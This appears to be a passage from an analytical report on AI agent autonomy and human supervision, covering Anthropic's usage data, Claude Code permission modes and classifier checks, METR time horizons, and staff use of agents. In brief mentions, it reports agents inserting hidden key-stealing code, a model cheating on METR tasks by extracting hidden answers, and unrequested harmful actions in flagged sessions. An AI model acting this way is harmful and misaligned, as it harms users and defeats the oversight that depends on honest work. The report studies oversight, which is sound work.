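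The upper bound applies only to human involvement that Claude could see in the context of the call. Suppose a law firm's agent drafts forty contract summaries overnight, and a lawyer reads them all in the morning before sending any out. The API data doesn't record the lawyer's review, so the overnight calls could count as having no human involved. Because this error lowers the estimate instead of raising it, the share of agent actions that a person checks at some stage could be either lower or higher than 73%.

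Sampling calls at random also gives more weight to jobs that make many calls. Suppose one coding agent makes 200 calls while a programmer watches, and 50 other agents make four calls each to send appointment reminders with nobody watching. A person is involved in half of the 400 calls but supervises only one of the 51 agents. In the study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and Anthropic warns that coding jobs with repeated file edits are over-represented. The 73% figure could therefore differ greatly from the share of agents that somebody supervises.

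The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions has the same weakness. If an agent takes 99 reversible steps and then emails the wrong customer, only 1% of its actions are irreversible. As agents take on longer jobs, the share could fall even while the number of irreversible actions grows.

### Less human involvement in harder tasks

Humans were less involved in more complex work. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on minimally complex tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks. Its examples of highly complex tasks are writing a compiler and searching without human help for *zero-day exploits*, which attack software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. This pattern may be surprising, since people have more reason to watch an agent when the work is hard.

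Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds, which seems plausible for any long job. It also suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow agents more independence in Claude Code. This second explanation relies on evidence from another product because Anthropic cannot directly measure how long API users have been using Claude.

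Two features of the data could also produce some of the 20-point difference. Simple tasks such as screening a comment or sorting a message contain a person's words, so the classifier may falsely detect human involvement more often in simple tasks, which would inflate the 87%. Some complex calls may come from tests of what a model can do, in which the testers deliberately leave the agent alone. The classifications don't separate tests from real use. If tests make up more of the complex work, the 67% is a weaker measure of how businesses supervise difficult jobs.

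### Risk and autonomy scores

Claude also rated the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one that it was operating independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and published the average scores of those at the extremes, including these:

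| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code to steal API keys, disguised as a normal feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
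| Checking that a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Several of the most autonomous clusters are routine chores. Checking a server every few minutes, for example, scores 8.0 because nobody directs each check. If the average autonomy score rose next year, the increase might come from more server checks and reminders, even if users were no more willing to leave agents alone with patients' records or live software.

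The cluster about stealing API keys has the highest risk in the table and high autonomy, but Anthropic believes that many such cases are security evaluations. It also can't tell whether any of the cryptocurrency trades were executed. It recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements, because Claude rated the actions by general judgement without fixed criteria for each level. The study covers a single period, from late 2025 to early 2026, so it provides a baseline for API autonomy but doesn't show a trend.

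### The same kinds of output in chat and in Claude Code

The June 2026 edition comes closer to comparing similar work, because Anthropic sorted sessions by what they produced. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher overall than chat and Cowork on the five-point autonomy scale, and it scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared. For scripts and code snippets, the difference was 0.53 points.

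Some of the overall gap comes from what people make in each product. Apps and games leave many more choices open than calculations or translations do, so a product in which people build more apps will have a higher average even if its users delegate no more readily. Anthropic attributes about a third of the gap, roughly 0.12 points, to this difference in output. The other two thirds, about 0.25 points, come from people leaving more decisions to Claude when they make the same kinds of things in Claude Code.

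Blog posts and articles took a median of 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code, even though Anthropic found that the underlying requests were similar. A writer who revises a post 13 times keeps more control over its argument and tone than someone who sends one prompt, unless that prompt is very detailed. Some of the Claude Code sessions may have had no writer present. A firm could schedule a program to start Claude Code every morning and produce a post, and such a session might also contain just one prompt.

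The choice of model also explains some of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among Sonnet sessions, the gap narrows by 0.11 points to 0.26. This reduction overlaps with the 0.12 that comes from the mix of outputs, so the two can't be added together. People may choose Opus specifically when they want an app or other open-ended work.

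Differences between the people who use each product are harder to remove. Anthropic's survey of Claude users, launched in April 2026, gives one indication of their size. Among respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to usage records, women (12% of the group) had a Claude Code share 6.3 percentage points lower than men's and an automation share 7.3 points lower, after adjustment for occupation. Even if every Claude Code session were automated and no other session were, the difference in products could account for at most 6.3 of the 7.3 points, and under realistic assumptions it would account for much less. Some groups of users therefore delegate more than others for reasons other than the product they use. If heavy delegators tend to choose Claude Code, the product comparison will include part of that difference.

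The comparison may also understate how much Claude Code differs from ordinary chat, because Anthropic combines chat with Cowork, which is an agent product. If Cowork conversations have higher autonomy scores than chat conversations, they raise the combined average and narrow the gap with Claude Code.

### How the migration affects chat data

Between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic, computing and mathematical tasks grew by 14% as a share of API traffic and shrank by 18% as a share of Claude.ai conversations. The decline isn't visible in the headline figures for Claude.ai, which are 34% for November and 35% for February. Those figures aren't comparable because Anthropic switched in between to a newer version of the American occupational codes it uses to classify tasks.

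When coding work moves from chat to agents, the automated share of chat conversations falls if the coding conversations were more automated than average and rises if they were less automated. Either way, the people who stay in chat may not have changed their habits, and the people who moved may be delegating more than before.

The published figures give a rough upper limit for this effect. Computing and mathematical tasks fell from 36% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 to 34% in November. If the share fell only because coding work moved elsewhere, about three in every hundred conversations left Claude.ai. Even if all three had been automated, losing them would have lowered the automation share only from 49% to about 47%, and the observed share fell to 45%. The migration of coding therefore explains less than half of the autumn shift towards collaboration.

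By February the possible effect was much larger. If we again assume that nothing else reduced coding's share, its 18% decline implies that about nine in every hundred of the August conversations had left. If all nine had been automated, losing them would have cut the automation share by about five points, which is the entire decline from 49% in August to 44% in February. The real effect must have been smaller, because an influx of personal conversations also reduced coding's share. It may even have been in the opposite direction. Anthropic describes the coding that left as "augmentative usage in Claude.ai". If those conversations were more collaborative than average, losing them would have raised the automation share, and the people who remained would have become more collaborative than the published series suggests.

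Counting conversations also gives a two-line question about the weather the same weight as a long piece of work, whatever the product. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic found that the kinds of output with higher autonomy scores tended to use more *tokens*, the units of text a model processes and generates, with a correlation of 0.68. Weighting each conversation by its tokens would therefore probably give a higher average autonomy score than counting them equally. A series confined to chat leaves out the longest agent jobs. If someone asks Claude.ai ten quick questions and has Claude Code rebuild a website on the same day, the series includes the ten conversations but not the website.

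## How coding agents are supervised: run time, approvals, interruptions and decisions

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, unlike a job in the API data, and can see how long the agent ran, what the user approved and when the user stepped in.

The longest runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, but the typical run stayed under a minute. Experienced users turned off approvals and interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. Most of these figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic stopped making manual approval the default.

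### How a session runs

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a discount-code box to a shop's checkout page. The agent writes and tests the code, then reports back. That is one turn. The developer then asks for a clearer error message, which starts another. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people.

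The developer can influence the work before, during and after a turn. She can start in *plan mode*, in which Claude reads the code and writes a proposal but edits nothing until she approves it. She can also write rules that always allow or block particular commands. While the agent works, it may ask her to approve an action (a *permission prompt*) or stop to ask her a question. She can interrupt it at any time. When it has finished, she can read the changes and undo them.

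The published figures cover approvals, interruptions and questions, but not what people read afterwards. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends automatic approval of file edits for people who would rather review the changes later in their own editor. Someone who works this way may check every line without approving any edits individually.

### Permission settings and the change of default

Claude Code has six permission modes, which set what the agent can do without asking.

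| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move, copy and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore the code and write a plan, but not edit the source |
| Auto | Take most actions, with a classifier reviewing the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Take only actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance; the software denies the rest |
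| Bypass permissions | Take nearly any action, with no classifier |

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without review, with a few exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending private data elsewhere. It also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

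Until August 2026, new Claude Code users started in Manual mode. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt asking whether to switch.

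Anthropic has since extended the new default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and cloud provider. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present still start in Manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, which would extend the change to people who don't write code.

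OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its coding agent, Codex, but more cautiously. On 23 April, OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review, a mode in which a second agent answers approval requests. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Codex's documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer.

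Any series of approval rates that runs through August 2026 will therefore show a jump that is weak evidence of a change in users' preferences. Anthropic notes that auto mode, the new default, also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This should make questions rarer and turns longer even if users' preferences stay the same.

### Longer runs at the extreme, but not in the middle

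In its February 2026 study, Anthropic reported that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th was stable.

The 99.9th percentile is the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. In a million turns, a thousand are longer, so 200 users who each ran five long jobs could account for all of them. If long turns were spread evenly, a developer who sends 20 prompts each working day would see one about every ten weeks. But they are probably concentrated among a few people, in which case most developers never see one.

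Anthropic argues that the longest turns are more revealing than the median because they include the most ambitious uses and indicate where autonomy is heading. It suggests the median may have stayed flat because Claude Code was growing fast. New users give the agent less freedom, so their short turns could offset longer turns among established users.

Long turns also take up a larger share of an agent's running time than of its turns, because a 45-minute turn lasts 60 times as long as the median one. If the average turn took two minutes, turns of 45 minutes or more would make up at least 2% of the agent's running time despite being only 0.1% of turns. Minutes therefore matter as well as turns for anyone worried about what an agent does unsupervised. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside analysis of Claude Code telemetry, likewise focuses on the top percentile.

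Critics replied that typical use hadn't changed. The newsletter Latent Space quoted the passage about the stable median and added, "Enough said." A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected to treating the extreme tail as a sign of autonomy and asked whether the figure measured capability or just "how extreme users use Claude".

The critics are right that the data show no increase in how long the typical turn runs. Anthropic may still be right that established users changed, because the median could have stayed flat whether newcomers masked a change or there was none. Tracking October's new users through to January would settle the question, but the 99.9th percentile can't, because it mixes everyone who used the product in a given week.

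After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the user base doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Both explanations involve a change in the mix of users and tasks, which could also have contributed to the earlier rise. If hobby projects lengthen the longest turns, ending the comparison in early January made the rise look larger. The rise began well before the holidays, though, so holiday projects can't explain all of it.

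The rise was also smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that users were also building trust, attempting bigger jobs and benefiting from product improvements. The inference is reasonable but limited, because a more capable model could also lengthen turns gradually as people switch to it and change their habits at different times.

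These figures cover only interactive sessions. A company that has Claude Code check its software unattended every night may be granting more autonomy than any user in the sample. In its June study, which has the same restriction, Anthropic calls non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity". The longest unattended jobs may therefore be missing from both studies.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

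Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic published these results five weeks before it launched auto mode, so they describe people who had turned off approval prompts under the old default.

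Anthropic thinks users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a rising auto-approval rate doesn't mean that people have stopped supervising.

The two curves fit this account, but like the chat figures on tenure, they don't follow the same people over time. They include only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February, someone had to average about five sessions a day. People who used it that heavily may have been more willing than most to turn off approvals even in their first week. Anthropic could check this by looking at how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50.

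The departure of dissatisfied users could have a similar effect. In its June study, Anthropic looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Users whom its classifier rated as novices abandoned 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If the users who abandoned sessions also tended to quit the product, that would help explain the rise in auto-approval. It would explain the rise in interruptions less well, because users who were unhappy with Claude's work had more reason to interrupt it.

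The default mode also contributed to the rise in the auto-approval curve. Everyone started in a mode that required approval for each action, so users who had always wanted fewer prompts would appear to change their preference once they found the auto-approval setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. New users have started in auto mode since August, so the informative figure would now be how many switch to Manual as they gain experience.

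Harder work may account for some of the interruptions. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks and notes that experienced users may take on more such tasks. Longer turns also leave more time for something to go wrong. In the June study, a novice's prompt sets off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If beginners and long-standing users differed to the same extent, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions for beginners and one per 133 for experienced users, so experienced users would interrupt slightly less per action. This is only a rough illustration, because the June study rates how well a person knows the subject of a task, not how long they have used Claude Code.

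The averages also don't show that the people who turned off approvals are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns run with auto-approval and users interrupt 5% of those, the same rate as beginners. The overall rate would still be 9% if they interrupted just under 12% of the rest. In that case, the people who had stopped approving actions would not be interrupting more often to make up for it. A breakdown of interruptions by permission mode would show whether this is happening.

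Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to add context or correct Claude in about 3% of turns.

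### How much an approval is worth

Evidence that people pay little attention to permission prompts best supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of these prompts. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve those too. The rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approve.

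Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approving had become a habit.

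The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify a change it was about to make. Still, even developers who caught several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would miss many of them, so turning off approvals may give up less oversight than it seems to.

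Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions in either mode. People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

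Many people in Manual mode had already switched off much of the checking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command, such as one that allows everything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with no classifier.

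The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. This is better evidence that people were loosening their controls than a comparison between beginners and experienced users, because it shows change over time. But a rule stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, so the share tends to grow even if people write new rules no faster than before.

The August default added a check for users already in bypass mode who accepted the offer to switch, because they previously had no classifier. It removed a check for users who had read every prompt carefully. Both groups would count as users who no longer approve each action.

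### When Claude stops to ask

The agent also limits its own run time by stopping to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it.

Most of these stops concern what to do rather than whether an action is allowed. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude stopped because it lacked a password or other access in 12% of cases, and to get approval for an action in 11%.

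Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. Complex requests also leave out more details, so an agent that asked about every missing detail would ask more on hard tasks even if it judged its own uncertainty poorly.

Claude's questions make it harder to infer from run time how much autonomy users want to give. If Claude stops after four minutes to ask which database to use, the turn lasts four minutes, even when the developer would happily have left it alone for an hour. The turn gets longer if the next model guesses instead, although the developer has granted no more autonomy.

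### Who makes the decisions

Run time and approvals are weak evidence of who decided what the agent should build. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

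In the checkout example, the developer might decide that customers can use only one discount code per order and that codes expire after a month. Claude would decide where to store the codes and how to check their expiry dates. She would have delegated most of the programming but kept control of how the discounts work.

The rejection rates support this division of labour. People turn down 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests they pay more attention to what the agent intends to do than to each command. The two sets of figures come from different records, one from the choices people make in the product and the other from transcripts. But people who ask for a plan may care more about planning than most, so the 39% may not apply to everyone.

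A percentage of decisions weights small and large choices equally. If Claude decides how the shop stores its customers' card details, that one execution decision could matter more than everything the developer decided about discounts. Decisions are also hard to attribute when the user picks one of three approaches Claude proposed, because Claude determined the options.

The 70% and 20% figures are averages for sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's main text gives only these averages, which don't show whether either share rose or fell over the period. For example, users' share of planning could have fallen from 75% to 65%, or risen from 65% to 75%, and the average would be the same.

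Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Because the work changed so much, even monthly data on the share of decisions made by Claude would have to be compared across similar tasks to show that users had become more willing to let it decide.

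Anthropic also found that Claude takes an average of around 10 actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. So even users who keep close control of how the work is done let the agent take several steps at a time.

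An expert's prompt leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. A Claude model rates expertise on a five-point scale based on how precisely the user gives directions, what the user asks Claude to verify, and which of them tends to correct the other. The rating measures expertise in the task rather than in programming generally, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

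Most of the difference in actions between novices and experts disappears after controlling for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. With these controls, Anthropic found that each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

More actions per prompt don't necessarily mean that experts leave more decisions to Claude. An expert may write a detailed instruction that settles every important choice but takes twelve steps to carry out, while a novice may type "make it work" and leave all the choices to Claude, even if it stops after five. The link between rated expertise and actions per prompt could also be partly circular, because precise instructions both raise a user's rating and let the agent do more before it needs further instructions.

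### The deployment overhang

Anthropic claimed that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, a gap it called a deployment overhang. It based this claim on evidence that the longest turns had steadily lengthened. It also cited internal records showing that its staff intervened less while success on their hardest tasks improved, and contrasted the turn lengths with METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

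If the longest turns grew between model releases, some users could probably have let the same model work alone for longer than they first did. That is reasonable evidence of unused capacity among the heaviest users, but weak evidence about everyone else. When a developer asks Claude to rename a button, the turn is short because the job is short, not because she is limiting Claude's autonomy. To show unused capacity in ordinary use, researchers would have to show that the same jobs turn out as well with less supervision.

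METR's figures can't fill that gap, because they don't measure how long an agent works. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation explains that it first times skilled people on software tasks and then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures on the same tasks. A curve of this kind can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

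A 50% chance of success is also a poor guide to when a user should leave a model unsupervised. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 1. The formula then gives an 80% chance of success on a three-hour task, and a 95% chance only on tasks of about 38 minutes. These values are invented, but they illustrate why someone who can't tolerate many failures might sensibly supervise a model on tasks far shorter than its horizon.

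Users can't easily tell which tasks will fail, either. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who can't tell which group a task belongs to has good reason to check the work.

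METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear success criteria and require little knowledge of an existing project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, since a colleague might reject code that passes its tests.

The five-hour estimate is also out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to METR data summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first estimated it at about 14.5 hours but corrected a statistical mistake in March. The corrected data imply that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

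METR's original tests then began to reach the limit of what they could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) ran a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research.

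In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. The models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who did not consider any of them useful.

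This result is relevant to how developers divide work with Claude Code. If models are better at work that software can check than at work that calls for judgement, developers have good reason to leave most of the execution to Claude and do most of the planning themselves. There could then be an overhang in execution but little or none in planning, and a single figure for run time would not show the difference.

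In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects more broadly that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark suggests, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, some of the apparent overhang comes from the difference between test tasks and real ones. But there could still be an overhang with a lower capability estimate, because users may supervise more closely than real work requires.

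Auto mode offers a more direct way to look for one, because it removes a form of supervision without changing the model. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, auto mode users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a codebase). This suggests that approvals had been holding some work back, but the teams and developers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. Comparing people who joined just before and just after 14 August would be closer to an experiment, because most of them started in a mode determined by their signup date rather than their own preference.

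## AI companies as users of their own agents

Since 2025, Anthropic has published figures on its own staff's use of Claude. They cover one organisation at several dates, which should make them easier to interpret than data from a fast-growing customer base, but Anthropic's own growth reduces this advantage. The company tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so roughly two-thirds of the people in the latest figures had joined within the past year.

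### Frequent use, little full delegation

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

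Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, offers answers in bands of 20 percentage points. The lowest band, 0–20%, covers both someone who could delegate nothing and someone who could hand over a day's work each week. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether "fully" delegating work meant no checking or light checking.

The two results are compatible if people used Claude for much of their work and checked most of what it produced. In the interviews, engineers said they handed over tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. They kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the company. One engineer compared his growing trust to his use of Google Maps, which he first used only for unfamiliar routes and now follows on his daily commute.

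Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it, such as dashboards and small tools that nobody had time to build. Agent use can therefore grow without employees giving up control of any work they used to do themselves.

The transcripts show a clear change over six months:

| Average per Claude Code transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
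| Longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Inputs from the user ("human turns") | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The first row gives the longest run in each transcript, so Claude usually took fewer than 21 actions between human inputs. The mix of work had also changed, with new features rising from 14% to 37% of use and design and planning from 1% to 10%. Building a feature takes more steps than fixing a faulty import, so the longest runs would probably have grown even if staff had supervised each kind of task as before.

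The fall in user inputs is better evidence of greater autonomy, because harder tasks would normally need more guidance. But staff may also have started a new session for each part of a job, which would leave fewer inputs in each transcript.

Anthropic recruited 68 of the survey's respondents through posts on internal Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The answers were not anonymous, and employees had a reason to praise their company's product. Both biases would tend to inflate the estimates of how much staff used and trusted Claude, which makes the low figure for full delegation more credible.

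### Fewer interventions and slower review

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents found that, among internal users, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't continue the earlier study's series. That study found 4.1 user inputs per transcript in August, fewer than the later study's 5.4 interventions for the same month, so the two must count different things or cover different sessions.

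The fall in interventions by Anthropic staff is more reassuring because Claude's success rate rose over the same period. If staff had only become careless, interventions would probably have fallen without results improving. But the fall doesn't show that staff were watching less closely, since a better model leaves even an equally attentive user fewer mistakes to correct. To tell whether attention changed, Anthropic would have to measure what share of Claude's mistakes staff caught in August and in December. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average across sessions.

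Success kept improving. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, gives a success rate of 76% on the hardest open-ended tasks in May. By then, reviewing code had become the constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

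overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster it became. Suppose an engineer used to spend 60% of her time writing code and 40% reviewing it, and agents make the writing eight times as fast. The whole job becomes only about 2.1 times as fast, and review now takes 84% of the remaining time. Most further gains have to come from reviewing less or having software do some of the reviewing. This increases the pressure to loosen supervision, even if nobody trusts the agent more than before.

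### When agents work more hours than people

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, written by two of its economists with an MIT professor and a data scientist at Atlassian. They combined employment and usage records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. Business Today reported that the combined hours of autonomous and interactive agents first exceeded employees' working hours in March 2026. By August, interactive agents alone, which employees direct themselves, were running for six times as many hours as the people using them. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The March figure includes autonomous agents and the August one doesn't, so together they don't show a rise from one to six times employees' hours.

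Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains how Anthropic counts the hours its agents work. The company adds up the time that agents and their *subagents*, the helper agents they start, spend generating text or using tools, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. For staff, it assumes a 40-hour week instead of measuring hours. If staff worked 60 hours, the ratio of agent hours to human hours would be four to one.

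The ratio of agent hours to human hours can be high even under close supervision, because agents run in parallel. Suppose a researcher asks an agent why an experiment failed. It starts eleven subagents to search different records, and all twelve run for half an hour. She then spends half an hour reading the findings and choosing the next test. That comes to six agent hours for one hour of her workday, although no new experiment goes ahead without her decision.

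More generally, if waiting time is left out,

agent hours per human hour = open sessions × share of time running × agents per running session

The October study found that interactive sessions were waiting for human input about 80% of the time, so they ran for about 20%. At that rate, a ratio of six to one would require open sessions times agents per session to equal 30, as with ten sessions of three agents each. This is only a rough guide because agents that run overnight add hours without adding to the assumed human week, so an employee could reach the same ratio with fewer sessions open at once.

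The long waits show that most sessions needed a person to continue. They are weaker evidence that anyone was checking the work, since a session also waits while its user is in a meeting or busy with other sessions. NDTV reports that one engineer told the researchers about "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

Financial Express reports the study's estimate that reading all the output of interactive agent sessions would take 424 hours a week in engineering and research, 43 in finance and accounting, and 35 in sales. These figures are plausible only as hours per employee, which means an engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it may not need reading, such as notes an agent makes while searching. Still, staff must be checking results and important decisions while leaving most of the steps unread.

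They have also begun to use Claude for supervision. The share of interactive sessions devoted to what the study calls *meta-work*, such as building systems to direct agents and monitor their performance, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures measure sessions, not the time employees spent managing agents. The increase could mean that employees are supervising agents more closely, or that they are relying on these systems instead of supervising agents themselves. An engineer who has Claude build a dashboard of failed tests may notice more problems, but she may also stop reading the code.

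Some of the new users were probably never able to check the code. Financial Express reports that coding sessions among non-technical employees grew from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. One sales representative built a dashboard and a sales pipeline in three to four hours. A salesperson can tell whether the totals look right but may not notice that the program exposes customers' details. As such users become more common, average technical checking falls, even if engineers stay as careful as before.

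### How much of its research Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct estimate of how its staff and Claude divide the work of AI research and development (R&D). The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give these definitions:

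| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement |
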